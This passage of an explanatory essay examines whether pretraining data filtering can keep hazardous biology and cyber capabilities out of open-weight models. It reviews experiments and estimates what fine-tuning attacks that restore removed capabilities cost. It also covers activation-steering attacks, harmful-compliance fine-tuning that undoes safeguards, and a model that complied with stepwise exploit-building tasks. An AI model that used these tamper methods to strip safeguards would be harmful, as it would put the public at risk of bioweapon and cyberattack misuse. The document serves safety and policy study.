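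Capability thresholds are designed to catch models that could enable a catastrophe, so they miss harm that comes in many small pieces. If scammers used a model to take $2,000 each from 500,000 people, the victims would lose $1 billion, yet no single theft would seem to justify holding back a release. Sexual images of children do grave harm at any scale. The model's own safeguard against both crimes is usually to refuse the request, and a domain-specific rule does not require that refusal to survive tampering.

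People who defend the narrower rule can accept all of this and still object to the trigger, because Model Y can write the same scam as Model X without crossing any threshold. A legislature that wants durable safeguards against these crimes should require them for every model that can help someone commit the crimes, regardless of the model's capabilities in virology. For fraud, that would include nearly every competent language model.

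Child abuse images and scams may need different remedies. The developer of an image generator could leave sexual images out of the training data, which resembles removing a hazard domain. A scam email, though, is an ordinary persuasive letter containing a lie, and no set of documents teaches only the skill of writing one. Banks and payment companies, which can sometimes stop a transfer, may be better placed to prevent the loss. These differences don't settle how much open development a society should give up to have fewer victims. Someone who would give up a lot of it for a small reduction in child abuse images has a coherent reason to want durable refusals in every domain.

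### Skills from outside the filtered field

A model without virology knowledge can still plan a project, write code and work out why an experiment failed. An attacker needs those skills as well as the hazardous facts, and a rule that covers only one field does not restrict them.

AISI's cyber tests also measure a mixture of hacking skill and planning ability. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from such results whether a model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If GLM-5.2 lacked planning ability, a model with the same hacking knowledge and better planning would be more dangerous.

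But an attack that needs several kinds of skill and knowledge fails if one is missing. Every capable open model can plan and code, so an attacker could get those skills elsewhere if they were removed from Model X. Specialist knowledge may be scarcer. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse, by RAND and the US National Academies. Both concluded that an attacker using the AI systems of the time would still need substantial expertise in bioscience. Those assessments date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. The reply also fails if a filtered model can rebuild the missing knowledge, which experiments would have to test.

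A whole-model requirement doesn't solve the problem either. No developer would remove planning and coding abilities from a general-purpose model, and a durable refusal helps only when a request looks malicious. In CAISI's tests, an untampered GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests with a plainly stated harmful purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build exploits step by step. A request for help with a purchasing schedule or a broken script looks even less malicious. If general skill alone became enough for a severe attack, the remaining option would be to keep the weights private. Özcan and colleagues consider that possible, and ask whether some models will eventually be too capable for any safe form of open release.

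## How long filtering lasts against fine-tuning

A domain-specific rule is only worth having if the capability a developer removes stays removed after someone retrains the model. Filtering the training data looks like the best available way to achieve that. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without documents on hazardous biology, then fine-tuned the filtered models on such documents for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with other safeguards. But each run cost only $50 to $200, and a later study of protein models found that less than $80 of fine-tuning restored nearly all the capability that filtering had removed.

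### How the filter worked

The main training set held about 410 million documents, so most of the searching had to use little compute. O'Brien and colleagues started from a collection of scientific papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of those papers and recheck each term individually, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set.

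The researchers treated the remaining documents, which the blocklist had flagged, in two ways. Their strong filter discarded them all. Their weak filter did the same during the main phase of training, which covered 500 billion tokens (word fragments). In the final phase, which covered 50 billion tokens and contained more scientific text, the weak filter used a small language model to check each flagged document. The researchers had trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell hazardous papers from ordinary biology. The strong filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase and 9.4% from the final phase. With the classifier, the weak filter removed 5.0% from the final phase.

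Filtering added less than 1% to training computation, even when the classifier ran in both phases. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accepted these false positives because they were more worried about missing a hazardous document than about losing a harmless one.

All the models, including the unfiltered reference model, had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. This makes the filter a much more convincing explanation for differences between the filtered and unfiltered models than it would be if they came from different companies.

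### Scores before any attack

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a proxy benchmark, WMDP-Bio, whose multiple-choice questions cover harmless facts that correlate with knowledge of biological threats. Without any knowledge of biology, someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a completion test of 1,076 questions, in which the model is given each option separately and the one it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

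| Model | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the completion test, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On multiple choice, the weakly filtered model scored half as far above chance as the unfiltered model, though some of that margin may come from skill at taking tests. To check whether the filtered models were simply less used to multiple choice, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 practice questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

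The unfiltered model was weak in biology. The team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full benchmark, and it finished at 53%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 72%. Filtering therefore lowered an already weak score by about ten points. It is unclear how much filtering would lower the score of a model like Model X, which scored 85 on its biology test.

### What 10,000 steps of fine-tuning did

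O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains small additions to a finished model that scramble its internal activity on hazardous text but not on harmless text. Before any attack, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse on the completion test.

The main attack fine-tuned each model on two passes through 24,453 papers from the expert collection, for a total of 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the questions in WMDP-Bio came from the same body of papers.

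The paper plots its results but doesn't tabulate them, so the ranking of the safeguards is clearer than the exact gaps between them. The circuit-breaking model returned to the level of the unfiltered model after only a little fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved, but O'Brien and colleagues describe them as still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model when the attack ended. Earlier safeguards of the same kind as circuit breaking had typically failed within a few hundred steps, which is the basis for the claim that filtering lasts more than ten times as long.

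O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not recovered the lost performance after 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, of fine-tuning, which was as far as the team ran the attack. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) misreports this result, saying that recovery takes up to 10,000 steps. Full recovery by the same method would take longer, but nobody knows how much longer. A better method might take fewer steps, and O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks would probably recover more than theirs did.

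O'Brien and colleagues' standard for success is also easier to meet than a domain-specific rule would be. They call a filter tamper-resistant if the attacked model still scores below the unfiltered one, while the rule requires it to score below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80, and the developer of Model X filters out the biology, which lowers the score from 85 to 60. If an attack then raises it to 82, the filter passes O'Brien and colleagues' test because the score is still below 85, but the developer has broken the rule. The experiment doesn't show which side of a threshold a filtered frontier model would end up on, because its proxy benchmark has no threshold and the models were too weak to approach one.

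O'Brien and colleagues don't expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little data.

Filtering succeeded most clearly against accidental damage. The team repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the new text had nothing to do with biological threats, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This matters a good deal for a domain-specific rule, because if a safeguard disappears whenever somebody tunes the model on ordinary text, copies without the safeguard will soon outnumber copies with it, even if nobody attacks the model.

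### What filtering did not protect

An attacker who has the weights can also alter the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but not on the completion test, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models more resistant to this attack, and perhaps slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

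Besides filtering, the team tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. The models became slightly slower to learn the real material on one measure, but in other tests the false papers often raised scores, perhaps because they taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. A developer therefore can't assume that adding misinformation will make a filter last longer.

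Filtering was even less useful for conduct. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned versions of two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. Another research group had trained one model on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered versions resisted the fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones, and were considerably easier to manipulate with a prompt that contained several examples of compliance. These are small models, but the result fits the O'Brien team's suspicion that filtering has little effect on propensities.

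### What the attack cost

O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four runs, which would mean a single run took close to 10 processor-hours and cost about $50 at $5 per processor-hour. They conclude that somebody could reverse the filtering for less than $100.

Another published estimate puts the cost at about $200 but doesn't include a calculation. If one run took 17 hours, it would have used 34 processor-hours and cost $170. The two estimates probably differ because they are based on different readings of what the 17 hours covered.

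The lower figure looks right for a single run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

> 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

At the processor speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume for their own experiments, this takes about 10 hours. However, both estimates are for an attack that left the filtered models behind the unfiltered one, so neither measures what it would take to reverse the filter.

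Still, training one of these models from scratch took about 15,600 processor-hours, or $78,000 at the same hourly rate. The $50 attack cost less than a thousandth of that.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for attackers. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment and skill to run several thousand more, and the extra steps cost almost nothing. But good text on a hazardous subject may be hard to assemble. They note that the makers of the WMDP benchmarks spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

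That comparison could overstate or understate what the data would cost an attacker. The $200,000 paid partly for test questions and for subjects other than biology, neither of which this attacker would need. But the WMDP papers concern fairly harmless proxies, and text on real weapons may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues say that it is not well understood how the effort spent on a dataset affects the attack's success. If data is the main cost, a rule that states its attack budget only in training steps or dollars of computing leaves that cost out.

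Steps are a poor unit for comparing how long safeguards last because their size varies between studies. One step in O'Brien and colleagues' attack covered about 30,000 tokens, while one in Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments covered 262,144. A safeguard that survived 5,000 of Maiwald's steps would have withstood more than four times as many tokens as one that survived 10,000 of O'Brien's.

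### Protein models, filtered and restored

Some of the most widely used AI models in biology are protein language models, which learn from proteins rather than English text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and the models learn to fill in hidden letters in millions of these strings. They can then help predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation. Developers typically publish the models' weights, which could in principle help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

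Several developers already filter training data for this reason. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins, and the resulting model was much worse at predicting viral mutations but hardly worse at predicting others. In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded kinds of genome and improved some of the capabilities that the filter was meant to limit. It is unknown how much of the lost ability returned, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

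Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training the unfiltered models themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model saw about 315 billion tokens. The team also built four filters, each of which removed everything that the next narrower one did and more:

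| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and their close relatives elsewhere | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

The models were tested in three ways. The most basic test was filling in hidden amino acids, scored by cross-entropy, an error measure, in nats, that rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The second compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The third was predicting which parts of a protein that are far apart in its sequence touch when it folds.

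Filtering barely affected the smallest models but clearly affected the largest. Removing all viral proteins raised the error on viral proteins by 0.173 nats in the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.006 nats in the 8-million-parameter model. The larger model's agreement with viral mutation experiments also fell by 0.124, and its accuracy on distant contacts in viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the error by at most 0.008 nats at any size.

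The effect of filtering grows with model size because unfiltered models gain much more knowledge about viruses as they get larger than filtered models do. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. This is encouraging for a domain-specific rule, which would mostly apply to large models.

Most of the loss, however, came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. They accounted for about 77% of the increase in error at 3 billion parameters, and were the only family in which the team could be confident that mutation prediction had got worse. For the family that contains influenza, the score fell by just 0.018. A regulator who looked only at the average would conclude that the filter works on viruses in general, when it had barely affected prediction for some of the viruses that people worry about.

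The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had held back, for 5,000 steps and 1.3 billion tokens. They counted a capability as recovered when the filtered model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Unlike the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, this one fully restored the capability. The table shows how much computation that took, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), for models trained with the widest filter. The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals. They cover the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover, which come mainly from viruses that infect bacteria.

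| Parameters | ExaFLOPs to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The dollar figures assume $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor running at 34% of its maximum speed. Recovering mutation prediction was cheaper, at 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the largest model, or $16 to $23. Recovering performance on proteins from the more dangerous viruses, those listed as pathogens of concern, was also cheaper, at 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs for the 650-million-parameter model, or about $4 to $6.

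Recovery was not quite complete. After 5,000 steps, the fine-tuned models scored more than 0.05 below the unfiltered model on at most two of 45 viral mutation experiments, and the largest gap was 0.136. They also got slightly worse at non-viral proteins. Neither shortfall would matter much to an attacker. After the same further training, the restored 3-billion-parameter model and the unfiltered one scored within 0.001 of each other on viral mutations.

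These results make the *Deep Ignorance* curves look less reassuring. The attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter language model used about 13 exaFLOPs, slightly less than the minimum that restored a protein model less than half its size. It also covered only 305 million tokens, while the largest protein model needed between 790 million and 1.3 billion. English tokens and amino acids aren't equivalent, so the comparison doesn't prove anything about language models. But the filtered language models could plausibly have caught up in an attack three or four times as long, given enough fresh text.

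The protein study may understate what filtering can do. The team trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and the damage from filtering was still growing when they stopped. They also left out the cost of finding data. That is reasonable for viral proteins, most of which are in public databases, but it may not be for other hazards, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data. The study could also overstate what filtering can do, because the team tried only one kind of attack and cheaper ones may exist. They also trained just one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes.

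### When permitted data brings a capability back

In another experiment, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measurements from 122 laboratory experiments, all on non-viral proteins. They trained it to rank mutations in the order the experiments had found, as a drug company might do with a downloaded model. The researchers then tested the model on viral proteins.

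Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model had scored about 0.257 before any fine-tuning, so training on permitted data alone had closed 63% of the initial gap:

> (0.214 − 0.141) / (0.257 − 0.141) ≈ 0.63.

The unfiltered model also improves when it receives the same fine-tuning. With both models fine-tuned, it leads by 0.091, compared with 0.116 at the start, so only about a fifth of the gap has closed. The fine-tuning most likely made both models better at ranking mutations in general, without supplying most of what the filtered model lacked about viruses. On a separate set of 16 viral experiments, permitted data closed 33% of the initial gap. Adding some viral experiments to the training data closed more, 82% on the first set and 51% on the second.

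The like-for-like gap is the better guide to whether a filter removed knowledge. A domain-specific rule, however, limits what the model can do, and an attacker doesn't care how good an unfiltered model would have become. Suppose a regulator had set the limit for viral mutation prediction at 0.20. The filtered model would pass with a score of 0.141. If a company then fine-tuned it on bacterial enzymes for a legitimate purpose, the new version would score 0.214 and exceed the limit.

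This is a problem for the claim that a domain-specific rule leaves people free to adapt a model. The rule restricts only the original developer, so the company can still do its work. But the developer's promise has to cover every model that ordinary users will make from the published one. The developer could leave a wide margin by filtering until the score is so low that permitted training won't lift it over the limit. That may mean removing neighbouring material too, which would make the model somewhat less useful to those users.

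The WikiText test in *Deep Ignorance* misses this problem because Wikipedia articles have little in common with specialised virology. Fine-tuning Model X on a law firm's contracts is similar and should not increase the model's knowledge of biology. Fine-tuning it on a laboratory's permitted microbiology work is closer to the protein case. To test whether a filter survives normal use, evaluators should therefore fine-tune the model on material closely related to the hazard.

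Filtering may withstand fine-tuning better in language models than in protein models if the hazardous knowledge consists of separate facts. Practice at ranking mutations carries over from one protein to another, but learning one laboratory protocol doesn't teach a model the details of a different one. Hazardous skill that comes from general understanding would carry over more, as mutation ranking does.

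### Larger models and falling prices

All these attacks were on models much smaller than the best open-weight ones, which makes it important to know how the cost of recovery changes with size. One simple way to describe this is a power law:

> C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

Here C is the compute needed for recovery in a model with N parameters, C₀ is the known value for a model with N₀, and the exponent k determines how fast C grows with N. If k is 1, recovery takes ten times as much compute in a model ten times larger. That would happen if every model needed the same amount of text, because compute per token grows roughly in proportion to model size. Larger models need more text than smaller ones if k is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

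Larger models learn more from each example, which should reduce k, but filtering also takes more away from them, leaving them more to recover. k could therefore rise or fall with model size. Maiwald and colleagues had guessed that larger models would need fewer tokens, but found that the greater loss outweighed the faster learning. In their experiments, the fraction of the original training data needed for recovery grew with model size, contrary to what Rathi and Radford had found with token-level filtering of language models.

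The exponent, k, can be estimated from the recovery table. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, model size grew 4.3 times and the computation needed for recovery grew 9 to 16 times, which implies a k of about 1.5 to 1.9. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, model size grew 4.6 times and the computation only 3 to 6 times, which implies a k of about 0.7 to 1.2. The range for the largest model is wide because the team tested it at only four points, but the two ranges for k don't overlap, so the steeper growth among the smaller models may not continue at larger sizes.

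Suppose recovery costs $50 for a language model with 7 billion parameters. This is the price of one *Deep Ignorance* run, so it is probably too low for full recovery.

| k | 7 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $50 | $250 | $1,300 |
| 1.2 | $50 | $790 | $13,000 |
| 1.5 | $50 | $1,600 | $50,000 |
| 1.9 | $50 | $4,000 | $315,000 |

At 700 billion parameters, the highest price is about 250 times the lowest, even though both exponents come from the same experiment. Applying them to language models more than 200 times larger than the biggest protein model is also questionable. The table mainly shows how little anyone knows about the cost of undoing a filter in a frontier model, which could be anywhere from a trivial sum to the price of a house.

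Whatever the cost is today, it will fall. Epoch AI estimates that hardware gives about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together they would make a given result 4.2 times cheaper every year. A regulator who wants an attack to cost at least $10,000 three years after a model's release would then need it to cost much more on the day of release:

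> $10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000.

No entry in the table reaches that level. Reaching it at 700 billion parameters would require a k of about 2.1, higher than any value in the protein data. Alternatively, the safeguard would have to be roughly 15,000 times more expensive to undo than the starting figure of $50 at 7 billion parameters.

The figure of 4.2 is probably too high for this purpose. Part of the progress in algorithms comes from better designs for new models, which don't help an attacker who has downloaded an old one. If only hardware improves, the attack needs to cost only $27,000 on the day of release. In the table, a model with 700 billion parameters reaches that cost if k is 1.5 or more, but not if k is 1.2. The true rate of improvement is presumably between the hardware-only rate and 4.2, though a sudden improvement in fine-tuning methods could make either figure wrong.

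Better algorithms still matter because they make it cheaper to train a replacement from scratch, which limits what even a perfect filter can achieve. Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, cost an estimated $10 million to train. If costs fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, an equivalent model would cost $100,000 in a little over three years. With hardware progress alone, it would take almost 14 years. Filtering gives time to prepare other defences, and how much time depends heavily on which of these rates is closer to the truth.

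A $10,000 computing bill would deter a curious teenager, but it may seem minor to someone who seriously intends to make a biological weapon and also has to pay for a laboratory, materials and perhaps helpers. That person would probably find suitable data and the skill to use it harder to get than the money, and AI agents that can write and run code are already making the skill easier to get.

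## Whether a hazardous domain can be separated from useful knowledge

Before filtering, a developer has to decide what to filter out. The developer of Model X wants to publish a model that can explain how a vaccine works but can't help someone grow a pathogen, and the same paper may teach both. Experiments show that a developer can make a small model much worse at one subject, such as medicine, with limited damage to a neighbouring one, such as biology. There is much less evidence that a developer can remove the dangerous part of a subject and keep the useful part. Offensive hacking looks harder to remove than hazardous biology.

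### Missed hazards and false alarms

Most filters rely on a classifier, a program that scores each document for how hazardous it looks. The developer removes everything above a chosen score. Because some documents will be scored wrongly, the filter will miss some hazardous ones and remove some harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Lowering the cut-off score raises recall but usually reduces precision.

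Even a good classifier has low precision when the hazard is rare. Take an invented corpus of one million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

> Hazardous documents removed: 0.98 × 1,000 = 980
>
> Harmless documents removed: 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980

About 95% of the removed documents are harmless. With a higher cut-off, the filter might flag only 0.1% of the harmless documents and 80% of the hazardous ones. It would remove 999 harmless documents but leave 200 hazardous ones in the training data instead of 20.

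The loss of 2% of a corpus won't be spread evenly, which would hardly matter, but concentrated in text that resembles the hazard, where a classifier makes most of its mistakes. If the hypothetical corpus has 30,000 documents on ordinary microbiology and the classifier wrongly flags 15,000 of them, the model is trained on only half of that material. A microbiologist would notice the gap even if a test of general knowledge didn't detect it.

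Real filters probably have this problem too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* filter at 44%. The filter removed 8% of the training set. If 44% of the removed text had been about biological threats, that topic would have made up over 3% of the whole set. That is hard to believe, so the true precision was probably much lower.

The hazardous text a filter misses also matters, because a model can learn a surprising amount from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. When they added errors to their filter's labels, the first few errors did the most harm. Larger models may need even better classifiers. Shilov and colleagues cite research on planted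 training data suggesting that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, the same miss rate is more dangerous in a corpus ten times larger, because the filter misses ten times as many hazardous documents.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The team had no labelled documents, so they generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version without refusals answered hazardous test questions, and the ordinary version answered harmless questions in chemistry and biology. The team then compared six kinds of classifier on these answers using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

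Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, when the team gave it a written definition of harmful content. Running it over a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

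At the cut-off they chose, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance:

> (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests, including chemistry and biology. This is good evidence that a filter can remove some hazardous knowledge with little loss of useful knowledge. However, two thirds of the margin remained, and when the team filtered more aggressively, the loss of useful knowledge was mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

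Chen and colleagues also tried adding a second stage, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rechecked the documents. This two-stage filter was the better classifier on the artificial documents, but a model trained on the data it filtered did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A regulator certifying a filter would therefore need to see tests of the trained model, since a high F1 score for the classifier doesn't guarantee that the model has learned less hazardous information.

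Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed. They also reported the results for all four kinds of weapon together, so it's unclear whether chemistry was easier to separate than biology.

AI companies publish few details about the filters they use. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, in which the company says it filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

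### Filtering words instead of documents

An article about hydroponic farming may contain one clause about E. coli and salmonella. A document filter must either keep the whole article, including that clause, or discard it all. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, so that only the clause is affected. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the clause as context for the words that follow, but the training program ignores the model's errors in predicting the clause, so the model isn't trained to predict it. In the other version, called removal, the program also replaces each of the clause's tokens with a blank marker.

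The researchers could only afford to train models too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous domain and biology as the neighbouring field to preserve. To label tokens, they looked for patterns of activity inside an existing model that corresponded to medical topics, then trained a small classifier on the results. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, because a word like "virus" could refer to virology or computer security.

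They compared token filtering with document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of the training text. When both methods reduced performance on medicine equally, token filtering reduced performance on biology less. They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that both methods were more effective on larger models. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could have matched the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and the document-filtered model with about 1/30.

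These ratios exaggerate the difference in ability, because a model's error falls slowly as computation grows. If ten times the computation cut the error by a tenth (an invented rate), a 7,000-fold setback would raise the error by only about 50%. Still, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of these models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

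Filtering also affected how well the models could learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions. They think a filtered model learns to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which would explain why the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. This suggests that a developer could teach such a model to refuse all questions about a removed field, but not to refuse only some of them.

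The labels came from AI models far more capable than the ones being trained. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, so its labels may be worse when it most needs good ones.

### What relearning costs

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers from the PubMed archive until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same to a model treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model to reach that point, while loss masking raised the amount to 3 times and token removal to 13 times.

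Glarou and Jaggi (2026) independently repeated the comparison in *DETER*, with models of up to 1 billion parameters, and added their own method. They filtered out medical documents, and once every 50 training steps they used some of them to train the model in reverse, making it worse at predicting them. The table gives their results for the largest models. The middle columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers to test questions.

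| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with reverse training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2,090,000 |

Every method damaged the model's knowledge of biology. Token filtering did more than twice as much damage as document filtering to both medicine and biology, so here it looks stronger but no more selective. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal damage to medicine. Reverse training did the least damage to biology relative to medicine, and its effect lasted about 20 times as long as that of document filtering alone.

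The absolute amount of compute is tiny. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training on even 2.09 million tokens would take less than a minute on one Nvidia H100. This looks alarming compared with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used without fully restoring their filtered models.

Style may be part of the explanation. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages, so even the unfiltered model had little exposure to the style of journal articles. A filtered model could catch up on PubMed text partly by learning that style, without learning much medicine. Shilov and colleagues' results support this guess. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and later fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, half of it biology. The model had already learned Wikipedia's style, and it needed 85 million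 tokens of biology to catch up, more than half of what the filter had removed. A rule's attack budget would have to be tested with hazard-related tasks, because a filtered model may learn to predict text in the right style long before it can do anything dangerous.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filtering requires a label for every hazardous passage. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is more forgiving. A gradient is the set of small changes to the weights that training calculates from each batch of text, and the method controls which weights receive those changes. In the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, it works like this:

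1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of 4,096 units in the layer's other main component.
2. For text labelled hazardous, the training program calculates changes for all the weights but applies only those for the reserved part.
3. For some of the text labelled harmless, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
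4. For unlabelled text, the whole network runs and learns as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero and publishes the rest.

Once the reserved part of the network has begun to specialise, it processes most of the unlabelled hazardous text too and receives most of the resulting weight updates. This limits what that text could otherwise teach the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues measured how well this works with the English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage into the rest of the network shrank as models grew, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

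An experiment on Wikipedia compared gradient routing with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Even the weak filter made the model slightly worse in those neighbouring fields, since biology articles help a model with medicine. Gradient routing removed more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring fields than the strict one, but it made training on everything else 5 to 6% less efficient.

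After deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered one, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. So the benefit of gradient routing is that it separates hazardous from useful knowledge more cleanly when labels are poor. There is little sign that it resists tampering better than filtering does.

### Removable modules for four fields

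In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related design, the sort of modular training that Amodei mentioned, on subjects closer to real hazards. Several of them work at AE Studio, Rosenblatt's company. They added four small modules to each layer of a network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The main network and the virology module both process each batch of virology text, while the other modules stay off. The virology module always learns from the batch. After training, a developer can delete any combination of modules from the single model.

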